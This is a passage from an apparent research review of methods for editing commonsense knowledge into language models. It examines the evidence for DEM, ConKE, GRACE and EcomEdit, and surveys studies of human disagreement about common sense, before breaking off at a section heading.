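The evidence comparing commonsense with facts is even weaker. Huang and colleagues show maps for one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, next to maps for one commonsense item. They rely on earlier papers for the general claim that facts sit in particular MLP layers, and those papers scored short answers by probability. The paper has no set of facts to match its 2,300 commonsense items, with phrases as answers and the same two raters. A difference between the maps could therefore come from the kind of knowledge, the length of the answer or the scoring method.

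### A recall test with two readings

Huang and colleagues ran a second test, without noise, on 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense items. They compared the state entering an MLP or attention layer with the state leaving it, using two measures. The first is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the second, they converted both states into next-token predictions and calculated the fraction of the top 50 tokens that the two share. Ten shared tokens give an overlap of 0.2.

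The paper explains these numbers in two incompatible ways. The description of the method says that a similarity near zero marks the layers with the greatest effect on the knowledge. The discussion of the results begins by saying that a similarity near zero means a layer isn't very helpful for the final prediction. That second statement is missing from the version submitted for review, so it was a late addition. The choice of reading changes what every measurement means:

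| Measurement | If near zero means a large contribution | If near zero means a small contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, MLP: near zero except in the middle | The middle layers matter least | The middle layers matter most |
| Commonsense, MLP: near zero in the front and middle | The front and middle layers matter most | The front and middle layers matter least |
| Facts and commonsense, attention: near zero in most layers | Most layers matter for both | Most layers matter little for either |

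The first reading supports the paper's conclusion about commonsense. But it also makes the middle MLP layers the least important for facts, although the paper elsewhere places facts in the front and middle MLP layers. The second reading fits the facts better but contradicts the conclusion about commonsense. Neither reading shows much contrast in attention, where Huang and colleagues report only some difference in the values for the two kinds of knowledge.

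Cosine similarity is a doubtful measure of contribution because it ignores size. Suppose the state entering a layer is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 0.1). The cosine is zero, so on the first reading this is a maximal contribution, although the state has barely changed. If the layer adds (−5, 0), it cancels half of the state, but the cosine is −1, which is far from zero. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly at right angles. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of GPT-J, the cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A value near zero could therefore come from a layer doing something unrelated to the question.

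Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, had already run nearly the same test on 1,209 factual statements in GPT-J. They found that both MLP and attention states changed considerably in the first 15 layers, after which the MLP states settled but the attention states kept changing. They took this to mean that attention keeps extracting different kinds of information, and that it mostly stores general patterns for doing so and only a little factual knowledge. They advised leaving the attention weights unchanged when adding new facts. Huang and colleagues instead take low similarity in attention as a sign that knowledge is stored there, and conclude that an editor should change those weights.

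### From PMET to DEM

The editor in the 2024 paper builds on PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer), which modifies MEMIT. MEMIT has the MLPs produce the whole change to a target hidden state. Li and colleagues thought this target was imprecise because the state also contains contributions from attention and earlier layers. PMET searches for two additions at once, one to the attention output and one to the MLP output. The attention addition gives the search more freedom, but PMET then discards it and writes only the MLP addition into the weights.

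PMET also makes larger changes in the earlier layers. In the first of six layers, it closes about 41% of the gap (one divided by the square root of six), while MEMIT closes one sixth. After 10,000 invented facts were edited into GPT-J, PMET scored 92.8% on rephrased prompts, compared with 88.6% for MEMIT, but its specificity was lower, at 71.4% compared with 73.7%. Li and colleagues also tried writing the attention addition into the weights, which raised the score on rephrased prompts by only 0.7 points and lowered specificity by 2.8 points.

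The Dynamics-aware Editing Method (DEM) brings the attention edit back and adds a separate choice of layers for each item. It works as follows:

1. The editor runs the prompt through the model. At the prompt's last token, it computes the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, and selects the three layers where this is closest to zero.
2. It uses gradient descent to find additions to the MLP and attention outputs that make the target phrase more probable. The search varies the text before the prompt and swaps in random names, so that the edit doesn't depend on one wording or one person. A penalty discourages changes to other predictions.
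3. It applies MEMIT's formula twice, with separate keys, gaps and old-key summaries for the two components, and changes the output weights of both the MLP and the attention layers.

DEM might edit layers 4, 9 and 17 for an item about marriage, and layers 3, 5 and 12 for an item about hammers. PMET would edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J for both.

Step 1 depends on the first reading of the recall test. It also measures similarity at the end of the prompt, whereas PMET makes its edits at the last token of the subject. Huang and colleagues say that DEM follows PMET's procedure for updating the weights. If that procedure includes the token position, DEM chooses layers by what they do at one token and then edits them at another, and it isn't obvious why the same layers should be best for both.

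### Results on CKEBench

Huang and colleagues tested DEM on GPT-J (2021) and LLaMA-2 7B (2023). They used GPT-4 to rate how similar each edited model's generated answer was to the target, so the scores below measure similarity, not the share of errors corrected.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 14.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
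| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 39.3 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 56.8 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-J, DEM | 60.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA-2, no edit | 18.7 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 42.9 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA-2, PMET | 58.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 27.7 |
| LLaMA-2, DEM | 62.2 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

DEM has the best scores in every column, but PMET achieves most of the same improvement over MEMIT in efficacy and generalization without wider edits. PMET was designed for facts and edits only MLPs in fixed layers. On GPT-J, it scores 11.2 points higher than MEMIT in efficacy and 31.5 points higher in generalization, compared with 14.7 and 35.6 for DEM. DEM's fluency on GPT-J is lower than PMET's, at 611.3 compared with 619.7.

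The case for DEM therefore depends mainly on the commonsense column, where it beats PMET by 13.8 points on GPT-J and 15.7 on LLaMA-2. However, it isn't clear what this column measures. Huang and colleagues say they measure GPT-4 similarity throughout, but they describe the gain on GPT-J as a true/false result and the gain on LLaMA-2 as an F1 result. The score uses a separate set of prompts in each item, probably the ones with "PersonX" replaced. If so, the random names in DEM's step 2 give it an advantage, because they prepare the edit for this test. PMET's search varies the text before the prompt but doesn't swap names.

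Specificity is meant to measure preservation, so the unedited model should score highest, but it scores lowest, at 9.4. DEM raises the score to 50.3. In item 9313, the neighboring event about an enemy has the same target answer as the edited event. Such overlap would explain the rise, because a model that has learned to write "to stop what they're doing" for the edited event gets credit for writing it for the neighboring one too. If so, the scores are closer to a second measure of generalization and can't show whether DEM's wider edits damage unrelated answers. Li and colleagues found that editing attention did cause some such damage when editing facts.

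### What the ablations support

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues tested this claim fairly directly by removing one part of DEM at a time on GPT-J. The last row, from the main results, shows how little the weakest version achieves.

| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Without attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Without per-item choice of layers | 57.6 | 31.5 |
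| Without MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| No edit | 14.5 | 7.2 |

Removing the attention edits lowers efficacy by 1.8 points and the commonsense score by 1.6 points. (The paper gives the second drop as 0.6, which doesn't match its own scores.) Removing the MLP edits lowers efficacy by 41.5 points and leaves the model only 4.3 points better than with no edit. These results suggest that the attention edits are close to optional, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the attention layer is crucial for editing commonsense. They give no error bars, so a 1.8-point difference might not appear in a second run.

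The attention-only test shows that DEM can't do much by editing attention alone, but it doesn't prove that attention holds no commonsense. In GPT-J, the attention weights that DEM changes are a quarter the size of the MLP weights, so an edit has fewer parameters to work with.

The choice of layers has better support, since the commonsense score drops by 10.2 points without it. The version without attention edits still scores 40.1, far above PMET's 27.9, so most of DEM's advantage seems to come from editing MLPs in different layers. Hase and colleagues' results for facts suggest that the layers may not have to differ from item to item. A single set of layers, chosen on validation data as Gupta and colleagues chose theirs, might do as well as DEM's selection. Huang and colleagues did not test this, nor did they try three random layers per item, which would be another useful comparison.

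### Later work on dispersal and long answers

The strongest challenge to the contrast between dispersed commonsense and localized facts came from the same first author a few months later. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o rephrase each one four times, and traced all five versions in GPT-J. If a fact had a fixed location, tracing should find much the same layers for every version. The top three layers for two versions of a fact overlapped by only 32.7% on average. (The paper's introduction gives 37.3% for causal tracing, but its detailed results assign that figure to a different method.) Two random sets of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by about 11%, so the overlap was above chance but too low to indicate a stable location. Edits to layers other than the one ROME uses also worked about equally well.

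Facts therefore also look scattered when the experimenter records the top three layers and changes the wording. *Capability Localization* concludes that tracing and two other methods can't localize individual pieces of knowledge at all. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, also suggest that assuming each fact sits in a few units may be too rigid. If they are right, the 2024 paper may have been correct that commonsense has no fixed location but wrong to treat this as unique to commonsense.

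Attention also plays a role in recalling facts, not just commonsense. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the output of attention and MLP layers in several model families. In models based on Qwen, factual recall depended mainly on early attention layers, and the paper recommends that edits to those models target attention more than MLPs. The benefit of editing attention may depend more on the model's architecture than on whether the edit concerns factual or commonsense knowledge.

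Research on long answers offers another explanation for MEMIT's poor results on phrases. *AnyEdit* (2025) notes that these editors change the state at a single token of the prompt, and that this change has to influence every token of the answer. Its influence weakens with distance, especially in answers of more than 100 tokens. *ManiEdit* (2026) likewise describes a single key and value as often insufficient for long text. On this account, the natural remedy is to edit at more positions, not in more layers. *AnyEdit* divides the answer into pieces of fixed length. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) divides it where the text becomes surprising to the model, which tends to be where one idea ends and another begins. This explanation fits answers of several paragraphs better than short phrases such as "live happily ever after", so it probably accounts for only part of the difficulty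 on CKEBench.

There has been little follow-up to DEM on commonsense. *ConKE* cites the paper but uses general-purpose editors in its own experiments. Research on editing long answers has mostly focused on other subjects. For instance, none of the four benchmarks used in *DynEdit* (2026) is about commonsense. One of them has targets of up to 458 tokens in mathematics, poetry, news, code and chemistry.

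The idea of choosing layers more carefully has lasted better. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose which layer to edit and compares this with two other selection methods on long answers. The layers chosen with gradients gave the best overall scores on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but not on the newer Gemma 3 12B.

The closest recent parallel to DEM concerns rules in mathematics and physics. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote altered versions of 200 rules, each as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical instance. One altered rule defines the geometric mean of two numbers as √(a + b), with √(16 + 9) = 5 as its instance. In GPT-J, tracing the MLPs showed a peak at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and one at layers 13 to 15 for instances. The peaks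 came in the same order in Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, but at somewhat different layers.

Their editor makes one change in the early layers for the formula and description, and another in the middle layers for the instance. Averaged over the four models, it beat the strongest competing method by 13.91 points on applying the altered rule to numbers and by 50.19 points on giving consistent answers across the three forms. The second margin probably overstates the benefit of using two sets of layers, because the competing methods edited each form separately while the new editor handled all three together. A fairer comparison would have applied MEMIT to all three forms at once in a single set of layers.

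These results support editing more than one region of the network, but they don't match the 2024 paper's account of dispersed storage. Each form of a rule has a fairly narrow peak, in much the same place across many rules, and the editor changes only MLP weights. An editor built on this pattern would choose layers by the form of the statement instead of searching for them for each item.

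## The view that an edit should cover a concept and its instances

MEMIT_CSK and DEM change different weights, but in both an edit corrects one statement. In *ConceptEdit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use existing editing methods to choose the weights and focus on what to edit. An everyday rule, such as "ill people want treatment", applies to many statements about flu, measles and pneumonia, and correcting one of them may leave the rest wrong. Their method extends each correction to a general concept and then to new examples of that concept. They renamed the method ConKE when they published it in July 2025.

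### From one event to a class of events

Conceptualization means treating a particular thing or event as a case of something more general. He, Fang and colleagues (2022) applied it to ATOMIC, the database behind CKEBench, in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*. An extended version of ATOMIC records that a person who gets the flu wants to get hydrated, but has no such entry for a person who gets a cold. Adding the missing entries one by one would take too long. Only 0.34% of the more common concepts in Probase, a large taxonomy collected from web text, appear in ATOMIC's events, and only 8% appear in an automatically built database with 45 times as many events.

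He and colleagues instead replace the particular with a concept in brackets, so "PersonX gets the flu" becomes "PersonX gets [disease]". Adding an inference gives an abstract triple, such as (PersonX gets [disease], xWant, see a doctor). Instantiation then fills the bracket with a new case, such as chickenpox. Their database, AbstractATOMIC, has about 70,000 abstract events and 2.9 million abstract triples. They produced these with linguistic rules and neural models, after annotators had judged a large sample of possible abstractions.

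Generalizing from an instance to a concept is the risky step. He and colleagues point out that chickenpox causes rashes and flu causes coughs, but an unspecified disease typically causes neither. The right concept also depends on the inference. For example, a dog can run because it is an animal, but it is furry because it is a mammal. If an editor picks too broad a concept, instantiation can produce many false statements from a true one.

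### How ConKE finds and widens an error

The following example is invented, but its stages are those of ConKE.

1. The editor takes "PersonX gets the flu" from the training part of AbstractATOMIC and asks the model to complete it. The model writes that PersonX then wants to go dancing.
2. A second model, VERA, gives the resulting statement a plausibility score of 0.1. Anything below 0.5 goes forward for editing.
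3. GPT-4o abstracts the item to "PersonX gets [disease]", with "see a doctor" as what PersonX wants.
4. GPT-4o fills the bracket with new cases, such as pneumonia and measles.
5. ROME, MEMIT or GRACE applies the resulting triples to the model.

Stages 3 and 4 follow *CANDLE* (2024), which used large language models and an automatic filter to build six million conceptualizations and new instances from ATOMIC. In ConKE, these stages produced about 160,000 triples. The corrected answer, here "see a doctor", presumably comes from the original AbstractATOMIC triple, though the description of the method doesn't include its source.

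A lot depends on VERA, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Vera*. They built it by training a language model with about 5 billion parameters on some 7 million correct and incorrect statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two commonsense databases. With the same cut-off of 0.5 as in ConKE, VERA's accuracy on four true/false benchmarks ranged from 65% to 93%.

Liu and colleagues also collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported in ChatGPT's answers in early 2023, and wrote a corrected version of each. VERA had a recall of 74% and a precision of 91%, which means it caught 20 of the 27 errors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 corrections. Its precision would be lower if fewer than half of the statements were wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 completions, of which 200 are wrong. At the same rates, VERA would flag 148 of the wrong completions and 59 of the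 800 correct ones, so more than a quarter of the flagged completions would need no correction. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from only 54 statements. Liu and colleagues add that VERA is not very robust to paraphrase and negation.

### GRACE's external memory

GRACE, unlike ROME and MEMIT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a memory to one layer of the network. Each entry has three parts:

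- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the error.
- The value is a replacement for the layer's output. Gradient descent adjusts it until the rest of the network gives the wanted answer.
- The radius sets how close another state must be to the key for the entry to apply.

For each new prompt, GRACE finds the key nearest to the state at the prompt's last token. If the state lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes as usual.

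GRACE changes the radii as edits accumulate. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1, and a new error lies 1.5 away from an existing key whose radius is still 1, so the two regions would overlap. If both errors need the same answer, GRACE widens the existing radius to 2, which covers the new error, and adds no entry. If they need different answers, it adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75.

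An edit in GRACE therefore affects only prompts whose hidden states are close to a stored one. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that edits are isolated, so correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States doesn't update its answer about the second-to-last. The same would be true of flu and chickenpox if their hidden states are far apart, so GRACE needs a source for the other instances, such as ConKE. Because instances of one concept can share an answer, a single GRACE entry can sometimes cover several of them.

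### The reported gains

Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J, ChatGLM2 6B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, gave the edited models events from the test split of AbstractATOMIC, and had VERA score the new completions. All three editors raised the share of completions scoring above 0.5, MEMIT and GRACE the most. This is a harder test than the repairs on PEP3k and 20Q, where the editor received the right label for every error it was graded on.

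Two graduate students who work on commonsense reasoning also rated a sample of 200 completions. They gave somewhat higher ratings than VERA did, but similarly favored the edited models. The best edited model did better than its unedited version on five multiple-choice benchmarks of physical, social and general commonsense. The largest gains were on aNLI, where the task is to choose the most likely explanation of a situation, and SocialIQA, which covers social situations much like those in ATOMIC.

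For the ablation, Zhang and colleagues ran MEMIT with and without conceptualization and instantiation. The models edited with these two steps had higher average VERA scores. The paper shows all of these results in charts and doesn't give the size of the gains in its text.

### One verifier for selection and grading

ConKE uses VERA both to identify errors and to evaluate the repaired model, so VERA's mistakes affect both steps. If VERA rates a bad completion as plausible, ConKE neither corrects it nor counts it against the result. VERA was also trained on the extended version of ATOMIC and learned to treat its entries as correct. An edit that gets a model to complete events in ATOMIC's style should therefore raise the model's VERA score, even if the model's judgment is no better. The score also doesn't reward specific answers, so a model that wrote "PersonX wants to rest" after almost every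 event might do quite well.

The expert check doesn't settle this, because the experts saw only completions that had already passed VERA. Suppose VERA passes 600 of 1,000 completions from the unedited model and 800 of 1,000 from the edited one, and the experts accept 90% of each group, confirming 540 good completions before editing and 720 after. Now suppose that half of the 400 completions VERA rejected before editing were also good, but only a tenth of the 200 it rejected afterward. Both models then produced 740 good completions, and the edit raised only the number that VERA passes. These numbers are made up, but the experiment can't rule out such a case. Having the experts rate a random sample of unfiltered completions could have.

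The benchmarks are better evidence because they have their own answer keys. VERA was trained on four of the five, but in ConKE it only selects errors and doesn't write the corrections, so any leak is indirect. aNLI, the one benchmark VERA wasn't trained on, shows one of the two largest gains, which counts against the worry about a leak.

However, four models and three editors make twelve edited models, and the comparison includes only the best. The others might have gained less or got worse. If editing changed each model's score only by chance, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the largest of the twelve gains would still average about 1.6 points. The paper doesn't explain how it chose the best model, so a gain of a point or two would be weak evidence that editing helps.

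The ablation also doesn't control for the number of edits. Removing conceptualization and instantiation removes most of the added triples, so the ablated version gets fewer edits. More edits of any kind, including plain rewordings, might have raised the scores as much. A fair control would use the same number of triples without the concepts.

It would be just as useful to edit only the abstract statement and then ask about flu and chickenpox. ConKE writes the instances in directly, so its results can't show whether a change to the concept reaches them. A separate dataset, also named ConceptEdit, comes closer. It changes definitions of concepts together with their linked instances and is used to test how the changes spread. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside two sets of facts. But the dataset's concepts come from DBpedia, an encyclopedic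 database, and its edits concern what a category means, not what people do or want in everyday situations.

### Editing or retraining

Zhang and colleagues report neither specificity nor relapse. The benchmark gains suggest that at least one edited model still worked, but they don't show how many correct answers became incorrect after the edits.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether each model received all 160,000 triples, or whether the editors applied them all at once or in parts. This matters because other tests used far fewer edits. In the ROME test on GPT-J, performance began to fall at 32 edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on up to about 5,000 edits, and Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 10,000. If ROME made all the edits one after another, its improvement over the unedited models is very surprising.

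MEMIT's formula makes very large batches difficult. It uses a weight, λ, on old pairs, and at Meng and colleagues' setting for GPT-J, those pairs count for about as much as 15,000 ordinary keys. If an editor adds 160,000 new pairs in a single batch, the new pairs outweigh the old by more than ten to one. Raising λ restores the balance but weakens the edits. The keys in GPT-J also have 16,384 components, so one matrix can fit at most that many independent keys exactly. Beyond that number, MEMIT optimizes for the best compromise across a large dataset, as ordinary training does.

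GRACE avoids this compromise but needs a large memory. In one of its original tests, which replaced false sentences with true ones, 1,392 edits took up 1,341 entries. At the same rate, 160,000 triples would need about 154,000 entries. Each entry in GPT-J would hold 8,193 numbers (a key and a value of 4,096 each, plus the radius). The full memory would hold about 1.3 billion numbers, a fifth of the model's parameter count. Shared answers would reduce the total, though nobody has reported by how much.

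So ConKE uses editing tools for what looks more like retraining, since it aims to improve one kind of knowledge broadly from a large set of examples. That isn't a fault if it works, but the paper doesn't compare the method with fine-tuning on the same 160,000 triples, and *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* shows that fine-tuning can be a strong baseline. Ordinary training on this kind of data also helps. *CANDLE* reports gains on three tasks after training smaller models on its output, and He and colleagues found benefits from adding abstract triples to training data. The evidence for widening the data is therefore reasonably good, but the case for delivering it through an editor is still missing.

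### Automated corrections for purchase intentions

*EcomEdit* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied similar checks to shopping. *FolkScope* (2022) had already argued that shopping databases hold mostly facts about products and don't capture the commonsense reasons people buy them. Lau and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for the features of 2,000 Amazon products and the likely reason for buying each one. GPT-4o judged the answers and extended the wrong ones to similar products, and VERA checked the results. GPT-4o and LLaVA, a model that also processes images, then wrote the corrections. Most of the 18,925 resulting edits were about features, and about a quarter were about intentions.

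Unlike ConKE, the study measures side effects. Reliability is success on the edited items. Locality is how well the model retains other product information, and portability is success when a synonym or a more general term replaces the product's name. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices.

| Editor | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
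|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46.31 | 58.68 | 38.69 |
| LoRA | 41.21 | 1.88 | 16.23 |
| MEMIT | 77.61 | 82.93 | 47.17 |
| ROME | 93.30 | 77.89 | 65.19 |

ROME makes the edits most reliably, but its score drops by 28 points when the product is called by another name. Widening the set of edits hasn't removed the need to name each case. Lau and colleagues also conclude that features are easier to edit than intentions, but their scores don't support this, since ROME and MEMIT are both slightly more reliable on intentions. MEMIT's overall reliability of 77.61 is also lower than its scores for features (83.76) and intentions (84.93), which is impossible for an average of the two.

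A bigger concern is that some of the corrections are wrong. In a human check of 1,000 entries, 90.3% were accurate, so roughly 1,800 of the 18,925 edits may teach a model something false. Widening a correction from an instance to a concept can add more errors. One model wrongly listed adjustable height as a feature of a set of white wooden children's chairs, and GPT-4o extended the correction to "White Wood Chairs", some of which surely are adjustable.

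For intentions, it's often unclear whether the model made an error. One model answered that people buy a pair of JBL headphones to listen to music and take calls. The pipeline marked this as wrong and replaced it with enjoying "high-quality audio for immersive listening experiences". Most shoppers would accept the original answer, and the replacement reads like an advertisement.

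## The view that common sense depends on people and place

One of the shopping edits replaced an answer about headphones, although most shoppers would accept the original answer. If such cases are common, choosing better layers or adding more examples won't help, because there is no single correct answer to write into the model. Support for this view comes from surveys of what people take for granted, experiments with unlikely and impossible events, and a philosophical critique of model editing. Almost none of that work edits a model's common sense, so it bears on the question only indirectly.

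### Disagreement about what is obvious

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) analyzed 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 claims. Each person rated 50 claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Plainly worded claims about physical facts came closest to being common sense, but Whiting and Watts concluded that common sense shared by a whole group is rare. Age and gender did not predict how well a person's judgments matched everyone else's, so preparing separate answers by age or gender probably wouldn't remove the disagreement.

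*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used the same ratings to compare people with 35 models. The score combines how often someone agrees with the majority and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. A person who agrees with the majority on 80% of claims and correctly predicts its view on 90% scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. The score doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, got 82.3% and outscored 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

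Of the 21 people who rated the claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Its own answer is an error if the majority view is the standard, yet few people would want to edit the model to change it. With 21 raters, the share of people who agree could be anywhere from about 37% to 75%, so a larger survey might reverse the majority label.

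Sayings like this one make common sense about physical events look more disputed than it is. Nguyen and colleagues note that people agree much more often on simple, literal statements. But they also cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new labels contradicted up to a quarter of the original ones.

Wrong labels do more damage in editing than in ordinary testing, because an editor changes the model's answers wherever they disagree with the labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements have wrong labels and that a model judges 80% of all statements correctly. It will disagree with 190 of the 950 good labels and 40 of the 50 bad ones. Although only 5% of the labels are wrong, 40 of the 230 "errors" sent for editing, or 17%, are correct answers.

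The evidence that common sense varies by place is weaker, because the survey didn't compare countries. The raters all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and judged statements in English. If people in that one setting disagree this much, people in different countries may well disagree more.

### Grades of possibility

Even when people agree that an event is possible, they may consider it routine or very unlikely. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and four endings for each. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the completed phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below are averages over all 70 openings.

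| Category | Example ending | Answers matching the category | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an air fryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell the impossible from the inconceivable, although their likelihood ratings for the two did not differ statistically. A single likelihood scale therefore misses this distinction, and a True/False label also loses the difference in likelihood between baking in an oven and baking in an air fryer. The ratings may also depend on experience, since someone who often bakes in an air fryer would hardly call it improbable.

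Most of the disagreement was between neighboring categories on the same side of the line between possible and impossible, so these results are less damaging to True/False labels than they first appear. People called 91% of the improbable events either probable or improbable, and 87% of the impossible ones either impossible or nonsense. A label that records only whether an event is possible therefore matches about nine answers in ten. The oven and the air fryer differ in typicality, which such a label isn't meant to record. However, an edit that raises the probability of "True" may also make the model treat the event as ordinary, and the repair experiments on PEP3k and 20Q did not test for this.

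Hu and colleagues then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives an ending after its opening. In five GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, average surprisal rose from each category to the next. A baseline based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. But the models' surprisal varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, though people's ratings of these events were nearly all close to zero. Researchers who want graded targets for editing a model therefore can't simply copy them from its surprisal.

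Models also make the most mistakes on the finer judgments. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, on pairs of sentences. A pair counted as correct if the model's score, or people's average rating, was higher for the plausible sentence.

| Plausible sentence | Less plausible sentence | People | Average of five models |
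|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 100% | 96% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 99% | 89% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 100% | 85% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 95% | 78% |

The models did much better on the first row than on the hard pairs of Michaelov and colleagues, probably because both laptop sentences use the same words, so neither contains a more closely related word. Kauf and colleagues also found that the models' scores depended heavily on wording. Scores for sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", correlated at 0.56 at most, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings.

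The models tended to fail on pairs that people also rated as close. In 4 of the 19 pairs that most models got wrong, the human ratings contradicted the official label. In one of these, an orderly assisting a dentist is labeled more plausible than the reverse. Some of the apparent errors are therefore due to doubtful labels. Others are clear mistakes. For example, most models scored a child scolding a principal as more plausible than a principal scolding a child, although people strongly favored the second. An editor can still find real errors among unlikely events, but would need human ratings to separate them from the doubtful labels.

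### What else should change

Suppose everyone agrees that a model is wrong to say that soil can't absorb oil. Correcting that answer should probably also change what the model says about sand, clay and cleaning up a spill, but it's hard to say by how much. Philosophers have long studied this problem as belief revision, the question of how new information should change someone's beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing faces the same problem, and they list 12 open problems.

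The right conclusion to draw from evidence depends on background beliefs, as a standard puzzle about ravens shows. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should count as evidence that ravens are black. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object, it proves the claim, but if billions remain, it hardly counts. Two people who disagree about how many remain can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same apple.

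People also can't easily label the consequences of an edit. If a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should adjust the probability that the species is venomous, but even experts may disagree about the new value. If half of the annotators say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Even if they agree on a number, an editor has to decide which expression of the model's confidence to change. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and changing one may not change the other.

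To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from Wikidata, a database of facts. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about it and trained a model with 83 million parameters on them. In this world, some properties affect others, so where a person studied changes the probability of each occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, counted the same sentences and calculated what a rational reader should believe after each edit:

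P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given school) × P(school)

For example, suppose 70% of people from school A become architects, compared with 10% from school B. If a person has a 90% chance of having attended A and a 10% chance of having attended B, the chance that they are an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. If an edit changes the chances for A and B to 5% and 95%, the chance that the person is an architect should fall to 13%.

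The edits raised accuracy on the targeted facts from 96% to 100% and barely affected facts about other people or things. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as a person's occupation, accuracy on that question was just 1%, and the model mostly kept its old answers. It also did not learn to label the newly inserted fact as true.

This is a severe failure in a narrow test. The model was tiny, the only editing method was a form of LoRA, and the facts concerned named entities. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. For commonsense, the Bayesian standard matters more than the model's score. It gives exact answers because Hase and colleagues decided which properties affect which and generated all the evidence. Nobody has a comparable account of how soil, oil and spills affect one another. The experiment shows that an edit can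 have a single correct set of consequences once the background beliefs are specified, but specifying them for everyday life is the main difficulty.

### Editing only what nearly everyone accepts

An editor could avoid much of the disagreement by correcting only statements that people agree on. Hase and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks, and criticize existing editing data for including claims such as "Los Angeles is known for its food", which one dataset labels false. In the survey by Whiting and Watts, a threshold of 80% agreement would keep the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic (89% agreed) and drop the one about showing up.

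The threshold needs more raters than most datasets have. If one person in five rejects a claim, there is still a 33% chance that five raters will all accept it. The raters also have to come from the places where people will use the model. The participants in *Shades of Zero* all lived in the United States, as did the people who rated the laptop, nanny and cop sentences for Kauf and colleagues, so their agreement can't establish what people elsewhere take for granted.

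A strict filter also leaves less to fix. In tests by Kauf and colleagues, models already did best on the clear-cut pairs and made more errors where human ratings were closer. Most statements about what people want or feel, including much of ATOMIC, would probably fail the filter. Some could pass if the question changed from what a person wants to what a person could reasonably want. People who would never plan a wedding carefully can still agree that someone else might. But judging whether each answer is reasonable doesn't determine which one the model should write. Agreement on the edited statement also doesn't show what else should change with it.

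### Letting the user decide what is true

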